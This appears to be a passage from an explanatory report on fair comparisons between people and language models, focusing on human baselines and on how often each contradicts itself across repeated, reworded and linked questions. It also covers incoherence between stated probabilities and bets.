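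A human score used for comparison depends on who took the test. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the simplest original puzzles than the Los Angeles students had, perhaps because the people or the procedure differed. A small sample also makes the score less precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of nine people has a standard error of about 7 points. Expertise can matter more than either. On the graduate-level science questions discussed earlier, skilled people from other fields did no better than guessing, so outscoring them is no evidence that a model would outscore a scientist in the field.

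Pay and practice affect how hard people try and how well they understand the task. Lewis and Mitchell paid a flat $7 for the letter puzzles, which gives people a reason to finish quickly. For a test with stories, they paid $6 plus $1 for each correct answer. They also included attention checks, and rejected four of the 263 participants in the letter study for failing them. The Milan students worked for course credit. A model keeps going without pay, so boredom is an auxiliary demand almost entirely on people.

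Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025 to get researchers to plan and report such choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, has similar requirements. A report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should describe the testing conditions and the resources people could use, and list any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and give another point of comparison. Reporting these details can't make a poor baseline good, but it would have let readers of the nested-grammar study see at once that only the people had practised.

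### What to equalise and what to adapt

Psychologists who compare species try to make the test fair to each, which doesn't always mean making it identical. Millière and Rathkopf want people and models to face similar auxiliary demands. That means keeping some conditions the same and changing others to suit the test-taker.

People and models should get the same information about the task. If people get examples, feedback or an explanation of what counts as correct, the model should get something comparable. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures how well each understood the question. An exact match is rarely possible, since nobody knows how many examples in a prompt are equivalent to an hour of practice. Testing the model with different numbers of examples at least shows whether the number affects its results.

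The instructions for people and models can be worded differently. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt modelled on their instructions to people, including a solved example, but every GPT model did better with a shorter prompt. Requiring the human wording would have lowered the models' scores for no good reason. But a tester who tries many prompts and reports the best result gives the model an advantage, because some prompts will do well by luck. It is better to choose the prompt using practice items and then test the model on new ones.

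People and models should also get the same number of attempts and be scored by the same rules. If a model can answer again after an error, or only its best run counts, people should be allowed the same. It may be reasonable to give models more runs because sampling makes their output vary, but the scores should then be averaged, which accounts for the variation without raising the expected score.

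It makes sense to adapt a test's format when the format isn't part of what the test is meant to measure. For example, there is good reason to describe abstract reasoning puzzles in words for a model with poor vision. But the description may give away part of the solution. "Three circles, each larger than the last" includes a pattern that the writer has already noticed. Testing people on both the original puzzles and the descriptions would show how much the descriptions help.

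Time is hard to equalise because minutes of human work have no standard equivalent in tokens. An equal time limit would usually favour the model, while an equal limit on written words would favour the person, who can think without writing. One solution is to give each as much time or as many tokens as they can use, then compare their scores once they stop improving. This suits questions about ability, but for jobs in which speed or cost matters, scores at several time and token limits are more informative.

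Whether to allow tools depends on the claim that the score is meant to support. To find out whether GPT-4 itself can reason about strange alphabets, a tester should withhold the code interpreter if it would do the reasoning, but may allow it if it would only do the counting. Webb and colleagues disagree with Lewis and Mitchell about which of these the interpreter does, so it helps to report scores with and without it. An employer who wants to predict how well a model will do a job should test both the model and the people it is compared with using the tools they would have at work.

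## Measuring how often people and models contradict themselves

Researchers can use contradictions to find mistakes without an answer key. Someone who says that whales are mammals, that all mammals have hair and that whales have no hair must be wrong about something, and a listener can tell this without knowing any zoology. People and language models both contradict themselves, and how often either does so depends heavily on how the researcher asks. This is easy to overlook when treating a model's contradictions as evidence against it, because a model that gives both answers to a question seems to have no settled view.

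### What counts as a self-contradiction

A *self-contradiction* is a set of two or more answers from the same respondent, like the three in the whale example, that cannot all be right on one fixed reading of the questions. Wrong answers can still be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks that whales are hairless fish is wrong on both points but does not contradict themselves. It is also not a contradiction if the respondent reads a word differently the second time, because the answers may then both be right.

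A person who guesses or changes their mind can give contradictory answers without holding incompatible beliefs at the same time. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo therefore set three conditions for a real inconsistency. The person must give the incompatible answers without a chance to learn anything in between, the answers must plausibly be beliefs and not guesses, and the person must acknowledge the inconsistency, which helps rule out a misread question.

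Some well-known examples of self-contradiction fail these conditions. For instance, people who find it more plausible that Princess Diana was murdered also tend to find it more plausible that she faked her own death. Later research found that this correlation came almost entirely from people who reject both theories, which is not a contradiction.

### Linked questions for people

In Sommer and Lombrozo's first study, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three linked questions. Some participants answered whether whales have hair, then whether whales are mammals, then whether all mammals have hair, an order that made the link hard to notice. Others answered the same questions in reverse, starting with the general rule. Another set covered the month in which officials certify the US presidential vote, the date in 2021 when protesters stormed the Capitol, and the official event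 taking place there at the time.

When the order of the three questions hid the link between them, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% when the order exposed it. Both figures are low partly because anyone who answered "I don't know" to any question counted as consistent. Many of the consistent people were wrong or unsure, so only 27% of people were both consistent and correct when the link was hidden, and 39% when it was exposed.

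The researchers then showed people their three answers together and asked whether they wanted to change any. In the hidden order, 23% of people did, compared with 10.7% in the exposed order. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to want a change. Of the 83 people who chose to revise, about 70% picked an answer that was causing an inconsistency. Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people want to be consistent but only check beliefs that come to mind together, since checking every belief against every other would take an impossible amount of work.

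A second study tested whether these people had merely read the questions differently. Its 274 participants each answered one factual set and one deliberately ambiguous set, both in the hidden order. One ambiguous set asked whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone who answers yes, no and yes has probably taken the first question to be about species of duck. Participants gave inconsistent answers to 37.7% of the ambiguous sets and 21.9% of the factual ones.

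On the ambiguous sets, 87% of participants with inconsistent answers blamed their reading of the question and 8% blamed their answers, compared with 56% and 42% on the factual sets. Only 8% of all participants were inconsistent, wanted to revise and thought that their original answer had been wrong. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate, and it probably is, since blaming the question is less embarrassing. But 21.9% is presumably too high an estimate of contradictory beliefs, given how many people said they had read the question in another way. Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves in everyday life, because the researchers wrote the questions to elicit inconsistent answers.

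### Repeated guesses

People are much less consistent when they don't know the answer. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess eight percentages, such as the share of the world's airports in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) found the same in 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who guessed again three weeks later.

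The published errors also show how far apart the guesses were, because

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (first guess − second guess)²/4.

For students who guessed again immediately, the mean squared errors were 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for the average. The mean of 589 and 615 is 602, which is 61 more than 541, so the two guesses typically differed by √(4 × 61) ≈ 16 percentage points. For students who waited three weeks, they differed by about 19 points. It is less clear that waiting makes averaging more useful, because in both studies the delay increased the average's advantage over only one of the two guesses.

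These differences don't measure how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers had asked for a different number and participants didn't have to believe either number. As Steegen and colleagues note, the differences do suggest that people's knowledge is a probability distribution from which they sample an answer. This describes a language model fairly literally.

### Repeated questions for models

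Suppose that a model answers a question with "yes" with probability *p* and "no" otherwise. Two independent runs disagree if the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round, so the chance of disagreement is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

A model that gives one answer with probability *p* = 0.9 still contradicts itself in 18% of pairs of runs. At *p* = 0.99, this falls to about 2%.

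The chance of at least one disagreement rises with the number of runs. If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance over *n* runs is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.9, this is 41% for five runs and 65% for ten. A rate of self-contradiction therefore means little without the number of runs. An average over many questions also hides how the disagreement is spread among them. A rate of 18% over two runs could mean that *p* is 0.9 for every question, or that the model picks either answer with equal probability on 36% of the questions and always gives the same answer on the rest.

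*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five runs to 97.4% of the 77 questions in one American law school admission test. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, leading models gave the same answer every time to 89–95% and small models to only 35–45%. Any two runs disagree less often than all five fail to match, because a single different answer out of five breaks the match but puts only four of the ten possible pairs in disagreement.

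When leading models missed a question on the larger set, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times, so agreement between runs did not mean that the answer was right. Taking GPT-5's most common answer instead of its first would have corrected only 18 of the 1,037 answers. One small model was less predictable, and the same procedure corrected 98 of its answers but made 58 correct ones wrong.

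People also repeat their mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people everyday reasoning problems twice, and they were 3.84 times as likely to answer a problem wrong the second time if they had got it wrong the first time. People and models that rarely contradict themselves may still be repeating the same mistakes.

Models seem less stable on questionnaires. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models received three items twice with identical prompts, and only 70.5% of the 139 valid pairs of answers matched exactly. However, moving from 4 to 5 on a rating scale is hardly a contradiction, and three items is a very small sample. The models' average ratings on a larger group of 35 repeated items were much steadier, correlating at 0.915 between the two presentations.

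At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so 2*p*(1 − *p*) no longer applies and most disagreement between identical runs disappears. Lin still advises researchers to retest, because rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can change an answer.

Temperature zero can also make contradictions between linked questions more common. Suppose that, in separate contexts, a model denies that whales have hair with probability 0.6, and accepts that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair with probability 0.95 each. With ordinary sampling, it contradicts itself in 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 54% of runs, compared with every run at temperature zero.

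### Reworded questions

Rewording a question can change which answer a model is more likely to give, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this. If a new phrasing lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 on a yes-or-no question, a model at temperature zero switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures how often models contradict themselves by giving them several versions of each question. Strict accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right in every version, and the disagreement rate is the share on which any two versions get different answers. As the tester adds versions, strict accuracy tends to fall and the disagreement rate tends to rise. Just as ten runs produce more disagreement than two, each added version is another chance for a wrong or different answer.

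Overall accuracy can hide almost all of this inconsistency. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered 76.3% of the original questions correctly, and 73.7% when scored on its most common answer across the rewordings. Anywhere from about 3% to 50% of the questions could have switched between right and wrong to produce this small drop, because gains and losses cancel out in the total.

A tester also has to check that the different versions of a question mean the same thing. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) suggests that some questions are unclear in any wording. It reports that people's retest accuracy averaged 0.82 on 68 survey questions, and that a model had more trouble predicting answers to the questions people answered inconsistently. Ambiguity probably explains both results, in which case some of the 18% shortfall in retest accuracy doesn't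 come from people contradicting themselves.

### Two tests of contradiction between statements

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, reported self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote. They had four models write descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, they then gave the model the preceding text and part of a fact, such as "He; was born; _", and had it write an alternative sentence for the same place. They counted conflicts between a sentence and its alternative, not between two sentences in the same description. For example, ChatGPT first gave 1955 as the birth year of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, who was born in 1957, and then gave 1960.

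The second sentence was not part of the original description, so the procedure is closer to repeated sampling than to proofreading. Sentences contained 1.6 facts on average, and a sentence counted as contradictory if even one fact conflicted. The rates for the four models, all now obsolete, ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, as with Freeman's birth year, which suggests that the model was often guessing.

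In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with logically linked questions, which asked them to compare every pair of items in a list in both directions, for example by date or by location on a map. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no timeline fits its answers. The researchers looked for the order that best fitted the answers, counted the answers that contradicted it, and divided that count by the number of pairs.

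On three lists of 20 dated items, GPT-4o scored between 1% and 14% and DeepSeek-R1 between 1% and 10%, where lower is better. Both did worst on the ancient items, probably because they had to guess more of the dates. On the locations of American cities, neither exceeded about 1%. Several small models scored above 50%, and the worst reached 89.7%.

The scale makes those high scores hard to interpret. Random answers would score roughly 80–90%, depending on the length of the list, and a model that always answered "before" would score 100%, because it would give two contradictory answers for each pair. The worst models therefore did no better than chance. Qwen3-235B, a large model, scored about 75% on the cities but only 8.8% on a harder-looking task about family relationships. That pattern looks more like trouble with the question format than confusion about US geography.

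The family task also measured errors rather than contradictions. The models received enough facts to work out the whole family tree, and the score was the share of answers they got wrong. A model could give wrong answers that were consistent with each other. At least one model, DeepSeek-R1, did contradict itself, since its answers made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

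### Repeated judgements of grammar

Few studies have put the same repeated questions to people and models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical, ten times per sentence. Eighty people judged the same material, ten sentences each. The researchers counted *oscillations*, which are changes from one answer to the next on the same sentence, and *deviations*, which are the answers in the minority for that sentence. Five yeses followed by five noes, the pattern expected from a change of mind, make one oscillation and five deviations. Answers that alternate between yes and no make nine oscillations and also five deviations.

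The models' chance of an oscillation was between 18% and 26%. They oscillated more than people on ungrammatical sentences, but not significantly more on grammatical ones. The most stable of the three models answered "yes" 89% of the time. Its stability is little evidence that it can judge grammar, because a model that always gave the same answer would never contradict itself.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the models had answered freely while people had pressed one of two keys. When they gave the models the prompt that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of four models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people. Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, which, for instance, marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong although 43% of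 people accepted it.

Hu and colleagues also compared the probabilities of matched sentences. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) fairly complained in *Reply to Hu et al* that this held people and models to different standards, because a model had to prefer the better of two sentences, while people had judged one at a time. The complaint doesn't apply to the test with the human prompt. Hu and colleagues' objections weaken the claim that models are bad at judging grammar, but they reported no new figures on stability.

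A follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), came closer to a direct comparison. It tested ChatGPT-4 in September 2023 on 40 of the sentences. The model was more accurate than people (80% against 76%) but also changed its answer more often (12.5% of repeats against 9.6%).

### Remembering the earlier answer

Even this comparison is doubtful, because people remember their earlier answers. Each person in the grammar experiment saw the same ten sentences ten times, and half of the participants finished in about nine minutes or less. Participants must have recognised many of the sentences. According to the published method, ChatGPT-4 received the prompts in random order through the ordinary interface, but we can't tell from this how many of its earlier answers were still in its context.

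A small extension of the formula shows how much this matters. If a respondent repeats a remembered answer with probability *m* and otherwise answers afresh, the chance of disagreement falls to

(1 − *m*) × 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose ChatGPT-4 answered afresh every time. People's rate without memory would then be lower than the model's 12.5% only if they relied on memory in fewer than about 23% of repeats, since 12.5% × (1 − 0.23) ≈ 9.6%, the rate observed for people. If they relied on memory in half of repeats, their rate without it would be 19.2%, well above the model's.

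The data from 2023 fit this explanation. People and models did not differ significantly in stability at the start, but only people became more stable with each repetition. Dentella and colleagues regard this as a real human strength, and it may be, because people could have used the repetitions to work out difficult sentences. Memory and better understanding would both make the answers more stable.

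The same formula applies to a model in one long conversation. The model can copy its earlier answer if the harness keeps it in the context, so *m* may be high. In fresh contexts *m* is zero. Neither condition matches a person who vaguely remembers a question from ten minutes ago. The order of the whale questions more than doubled the rate of inconsistency in people, but it can't affect a model that answers each question in a fresh context.

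When people are retested after a longer interval, their answers may change because they have forgotten things, learned things or changed mood. Repeated runs of an unchanged model vary only because of sampling and small technical differences. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares the retest reliability of models that stand in for survey respondents with a figure of 0.78 pooled from published studies of people. A model that exceeds 0.78 has not necessarily shown steadier opinions than a person, because fewer things could change its answers.

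Disagreement among different people does not measure how often a person contradicts themselves. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found that ratings varied less across runs of one model than across people, but this does not show that the model contradicts itself less often than a person does.

### A matched design

A fair comparison could start from Sommer and Lombrozo's method but would need many more sets of linked questions. Their 500 participants could share four sets because each participant was a different person. Running one model 500 times on four sets would give a precise result for those sets but would show little about how often the model contradicts itself on others. With 100 new, unpublished sets, a contradiction rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points for each model. People could answer 20 sets each, mixed with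 unrelated questions.

People and models would take the test under two conditions. In the first, both have a record of all their earlier answers, which people see on the screen and models have in the context. In the second, models answer every question in a fresh context, and people answer the linked questions several weeks apart. A delay can't fully erase people's memory of the earlier questions, and a longer one gives them more time to learn. The researchers should therefore try more than one delay, and ask people afterwards whether they remembered the questions or had looked anything up.

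People and models would get the same questions, with the same wording and the same answer options, including "I don't know". The test would later repeat some questions word for word and reword others. The repeated questions show how often each respondent's answers change when the wording doesn't, and only disagreement above that baseline is due to the wording. Models should take the test at their default temperature and again at zero.

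At the end, respondents would see their answers to each set together and say whether they wanted to change any, and why. Ambiguous sets like the one about ducks would show whether they can tell an ambiguous question from a mistaken answer. Models need a further control, which is to invite them to revise consistent answers too, because many are trained in ways that make them agreeable and may change an answer just because they were asked about it. If a model revises consistent answers as readily as inconsistent ones, its revisions are not evidence that it detected a contradiction.

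The results should compare each model with the spread of contradiction rates among individual people, not just with the average, because few people may be close to the average. They should also include how often each person or model chose "I don't know", since a respondent that always chooses it will never contradict itself.

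## Interpreting different kinds of self-contradiction

Two models can contradict themselves equally often but in different ways. One may change its answer whenever a user objects, while the other turns down bets that its own forecasts favour. The first problem matters more to a student arguing with an AI tutor, and the second to an investor. Some researchers also treat contradictions as evidence that language models have no beliefs at all, a much stronger conclusion that some kinds of contradiction support better than others.

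### Wording

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models the same decisions in three forms. In one task, the model had to decide whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. The first form was an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. The second was a statement that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third was a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

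All three forms call for the same choice. If the probability of disease is *p* and the bet wins *r* points when disease is present and loses one point otherwise, the average gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*). This is positive when *p* > 1/(*r* + 1), so the threshold is one third when *r* = 2. But weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to make the same choice in the other forms. The strongest models showed almost no difference.

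People are also subject to framing effects, and may choose differently depending on whether a doctor quotes a survival rate or a death rate. Someone who wants better odds before betting may dislike losing, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that this could be rational. The comparison does not extend to the stakes, because nobody has shown that losing a point in a prompt harms a model in any way.

### A user's challenge

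Changing an answer after someone calls it wrong can be sensible, because the objection is evidence. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) therefore didn't count changed answers as errors. They told seven models that their answers were incorrect, and measured whether the models were more likely to change answers they were less sure of. A score of +1 means that a model always kept answers it was surer of more often than answers it was less sure of, and −1 means the reverse.

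GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44, though both are now old models. Such scores can depend heavily on how confidence is measured. Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on short factual questions looked perverse, with a score of −0.89, when the researchers took its confidence from the probabilities it gave its answers, but fairly sensible, with a score of +0.64, when they estimated confidence by sampling.

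A model that changes its answer when challenged is most like a student whose examiner says "no, that's wrong". The student may give in out of politeness and still believe the first answer, so the new answer doesn't show whether they have changed their mind. The same is true of a model trained to please. But a student who is really persuaded usually stays persuaded the next day, while a new instance of the model starts without the conversation and will probably give the first answer again.

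### Persona and language

As an earlier section described, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on personality questionnaires changed when a prompt gave it a character to play. An actor's answers also change between a role and an interview, and we wouldn't call the actor inconsistent. But the comparison is limited because an actor has opinions outside the role. A model's ordinary voice is also a persona, created by post-training, so the model may have no opinions apart from those of its personas.

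Opposite answers to the same question can both be correct when the question is asked in different languages. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who has never skied but has learned about it from textbooks and videos. Asked whether this person knows how to ski, 68% of Japanese speakers said yes, compared with 19% of English speakers. In a second story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. Here, 79% of English speakers said that the person knows how, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers. The researchers gave chatbots cases like these in both languages and found that answers differed between the languages and between the models.

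If the Japanese phrase for "knows how" differs in meaning from the English one, a model that says yes in Japanese and no in English is following each language's usage rather than contradicting itself. If it gave the same answer in both, its answer would differ from that of most speakers of one of the languages. Mizumoto and colleagues think that developers have to choose which kind of consistency they want, and that nobody yet knows which is right.

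The percentages come from two separate groups of people, so they don't show how a bilingual person, the obvious human comparison, would answer in each language. The comparison also fails for plain facts, because someone who learns the date of a battle in Japanese can normally give it in English, whereas models transfer knowledge between languages less reliably. A model that gives a different date in each language is really contradicting itself.

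### Stated probabilities and actions

Pal and colleagues also asked their models for the probability of future events, using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then had the models bet on the same events at the market's odds. Suppose that a share pays $1 if the event happens and costs *m* dollars, and that the model's probability *p* is higher than *m*. A model that wants the highest average winnings should bet everything it is allowed to. One that wants the highest average logarithm of its wealth, which is a more cautious goal, should stake the fraction

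(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.4, that is a third of its money. Under either goal, it should bet on the event, not against it.

Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Poor arithmetic does not fully explain this, since most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. The models' choices of side were also quite stable, with a correlation of about 85–90% between the two goals.

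The models had new information when they bet, because they hadn't received the market's odds before then. But a forecaster who moves part of the way towards the market should still bet on the same side. If someone thinks an event has a 30% chance, sees a price of 50 cents and adjusts to 40%, the share is still too expensive. The odds would explain a reversal only if they led the model to rethink the question altogether.

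People also decline to bet on what they say they believe, often because they can't afford to lose or didn't mean what they said. Economists try to address this by paying people for accurate forecasts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) points out that it is hard to offer a model a credible incentive, or to justify any assumption about what it values.

Their own test avoids both problems. Suppose a model assigns a 20% chance of disease to a group of patients. If those it decides to treat turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions reflected information that the 20% estimate left out. In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained such information, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

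### A choice that nobody wrote down

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of twenty questions. The researchers gave a model ten numbers and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions to find the number. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model, in the copy, which number it had chosen, so the question never appeared in the game itself. Another version used ten things, such as animals, instead of numbers.

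GPT-4o never openly contradicted itself in either version, but in the copies, the number it named changed on 43% of turns and the thing it named changed on 23%. Its answer changed at least once in every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number on every turn but a different thing on only 12% of turns. Letting models reason first sometimes reduced the changes and sometimes increased them. The changes stopped when the chosen target was written into the context.

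A child who hasn't thought of an animal can play in much the same way, answering each question so that at least one animal still fits. GPT-4o may have done this too. Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift in an internal goal, but their question assumes that the model made a choice. If it didn't, it was just forced to make one up in each copy of the conversation.

A child who has chosen a number can remember it without saying it. The conversation contains no record of the model's choice, so the model has to choose the same number again each time someone asks. It could do so, for example by always choosing the smallest number that fits, but these models didn't.

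### Contradictions inside one utterance

When asked about a place it planned to visit, the language model OPT-66B replied that it had been there before and that the place was in a country it had never been to. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) report this example in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*. They checked 50 contradictory replies from each of eight models for contradictions within the reply itself. Seven of the models produced at least four such replies, while none of 200 contradictory replies written by people had this kind of contradiction.

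A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that people never do this. The human replies came from a dataset for which people wrote contradictory replies on purpose, and someone who means to contradict an earlier statement has no reason to muddle the new one. The comparison looks at the form contradictions take and doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary talk. The eight models are also several generations old.

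People can lose track halfway through a sentence. They often hear the mistake and correct it, and a listener can usually tell which half they meant. A model can also add a correction, but if it doesn't, nothing in the reply shows which half is the mistake.

### The case against belief

Bets against stated probabilities are one reason to doubt that models have beliefs. Another is that models seem to handle new evidence badly. Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements and recorded the probability they assigned to diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and recorded it again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability should have been:

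new odds = old odds × (likelihood with diabetes / likelihood without diabetes).

The average squared difference between the two probabilities was 0.06 for the best model and about 0.25 for the worst, so the two typically differed by about 24 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, as though more information had made the model's estimate worse.

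The way the researchers measured these probabilities weakens this result. The models could reply only with T or F, and the researchers used the probability of the letter T as the model's probability of diabetes. A coherent doctor who moved from 40% to 60% and always named the likelier diagnosis would say F and then T, and this method would record a jump from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. No sensible likelihoods would account for that jump, even though the doctor had updated correctly. The researchers had also tried asking for probabilities in words, but the models often refused.

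The gap between the probability of an answer and the probability of an event is central to a more ambitious argument. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must give incoherent forecasts. Suppose that A and B can't both happen, and that a model's training leaves it divided among three hypotheses about their probabilities:

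| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. But a model that always gives the most likely answer will output 30% for A and 40% for B, following the first hypothesis. It will then output 30% for "A or B", because the other two hypotheses agree on that figure and together have more weight than the first. A sensible person would average the hypotheses and say 21%, 25% and 46%, where the first two figures add up to the third.

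A bookmaker can exploit such a model with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the model accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. If each bet pays $100, the model buys A for $30 and B for $40 and sells "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, so it loses $40. Goldstein applies the same reasoning to choices. A model that has several conflicting rankings can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, much as a committee can when it votes on two options at a time. Someone could then keep charging it a small fee for each swap.

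The argument assumes that a model stays uncertain about which number to give. Goldstein thinks this uncertainty is built in, since human text is varied and training rewards models for matching that variety. That is convincing for a model that has only been pretrained. But post-training rewards good answers and need not preserve variety, and a reasoning model can work out the 21% before it replies. It may still reach different numbers on separate runs, so perfect coherence remains unlikely.

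But the incoherence may be small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, answered 14 linked questions about share prices on each of 100 occasions. A bookmaker could have made an average guaranteed profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. The profit was at least one cent on only six occasions. Rounding can't explain the result, so Goldstein is right that such a model can be exploited, but this one would have lost far less than $40.

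### From incoherence to the absence of belief

Contradictions count against a system having beliefs mainly on a view called *interpretationism*. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. On the strictest version, a single cycle of preferences would rule out beliefs and desires altogether.

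That version would also rule out beliefs in people. Pal and colleagues mention that people neglect base rates and adjust too little to new evidence, and Goldstein cites research from 1954 suggesting that human preferences can be circular. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, from 2024, found that models' judgments deviate from the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's. If people can have beliefs despite these lapses, the lapses alone don't show that models lack them.

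Goldstein accepts this, but explains human and model lapses differently. Human lapses look like noise or specific biases that disturb a basically sensible process. For a model, he says, the better explanation of everything it outputs is that it follows its token probabilities.

This conclusion seems hasty. A complete account of someone's neurons would also explain all their behaviour, but we wouldn't conclude that they believe nothing. Token probabilities don't help much in predicting how a model will respond to a question nobody has asked it yet. If assuming that the model has a belief gives a good prediction, an interpretationist has reason to assume it.

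People also break the norms of coherence, so breaking them doesn't by itself show that a model lacks beliefs. This comparison isn't evidence that a model has beliefs, though, and one that breaks the norms far more often than people do would still be a poor candidate. Goldstein suggests that behaving coherently as often as people do might be enough. The studies of bets and updating described here didn't give people the same tasks, so they don't show whether any model meets that standard.

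Models seem to become more coherent as they improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models came closer to updating their beliefs correctly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models widely violated the axioms of rational choice, but did so less when they reasoned for longer. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updating got worse over long games.

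### One inferred belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the interpretationist's condition directly in three domains. In the first, models read a real patient's details, such as age and blood pressure history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

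Each domain had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case. In three prompts, the model estimated how likely the unknown was, once as a number, once as a range and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it made a decision. One of these was a plain choice, and the other 12 were the threshold, cost and betting versions described above, each with four different odds.

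Their statistical model gives every case a single number *z* between 0 and 1, interpreted as the language model's degree of belief. The numerical forecast should equal *z* on average. For decision prompt *j*, the chance of choosing, say, to screen the patient follows

logit(chance) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*),

where logit stands for log odds and *β*ⱼ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the choice more likely. The researchers fitted *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ on some cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse.

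For the strongest models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers. The results were much worse for weak models. Adding a second number per case or allowing more complicated curves hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the single numerical forecast achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, so asking such a model directly is mostly enough to find out what it believes.

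This finding is compatible with what Pal and colleagues found, though it looks like the opposite. Smolin and Wilder included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and asked for reasoning before each answer. They also treated each answer as a noisy measurement of a belief rather than the belief itself.

That last choice makes their main test lenient, because every prompt has its own *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ. Suppose a model accepts a bet at 2 to 1 only if it puts the probability above 70%, when anything over 33.3% should be enough. If it reports a probability of 60%, it will turn down the bet, even though the bet would be very profitable at that probability. As long as it does this reliably, the fitted mapping compensates for the mistake and the model counts as coherent.

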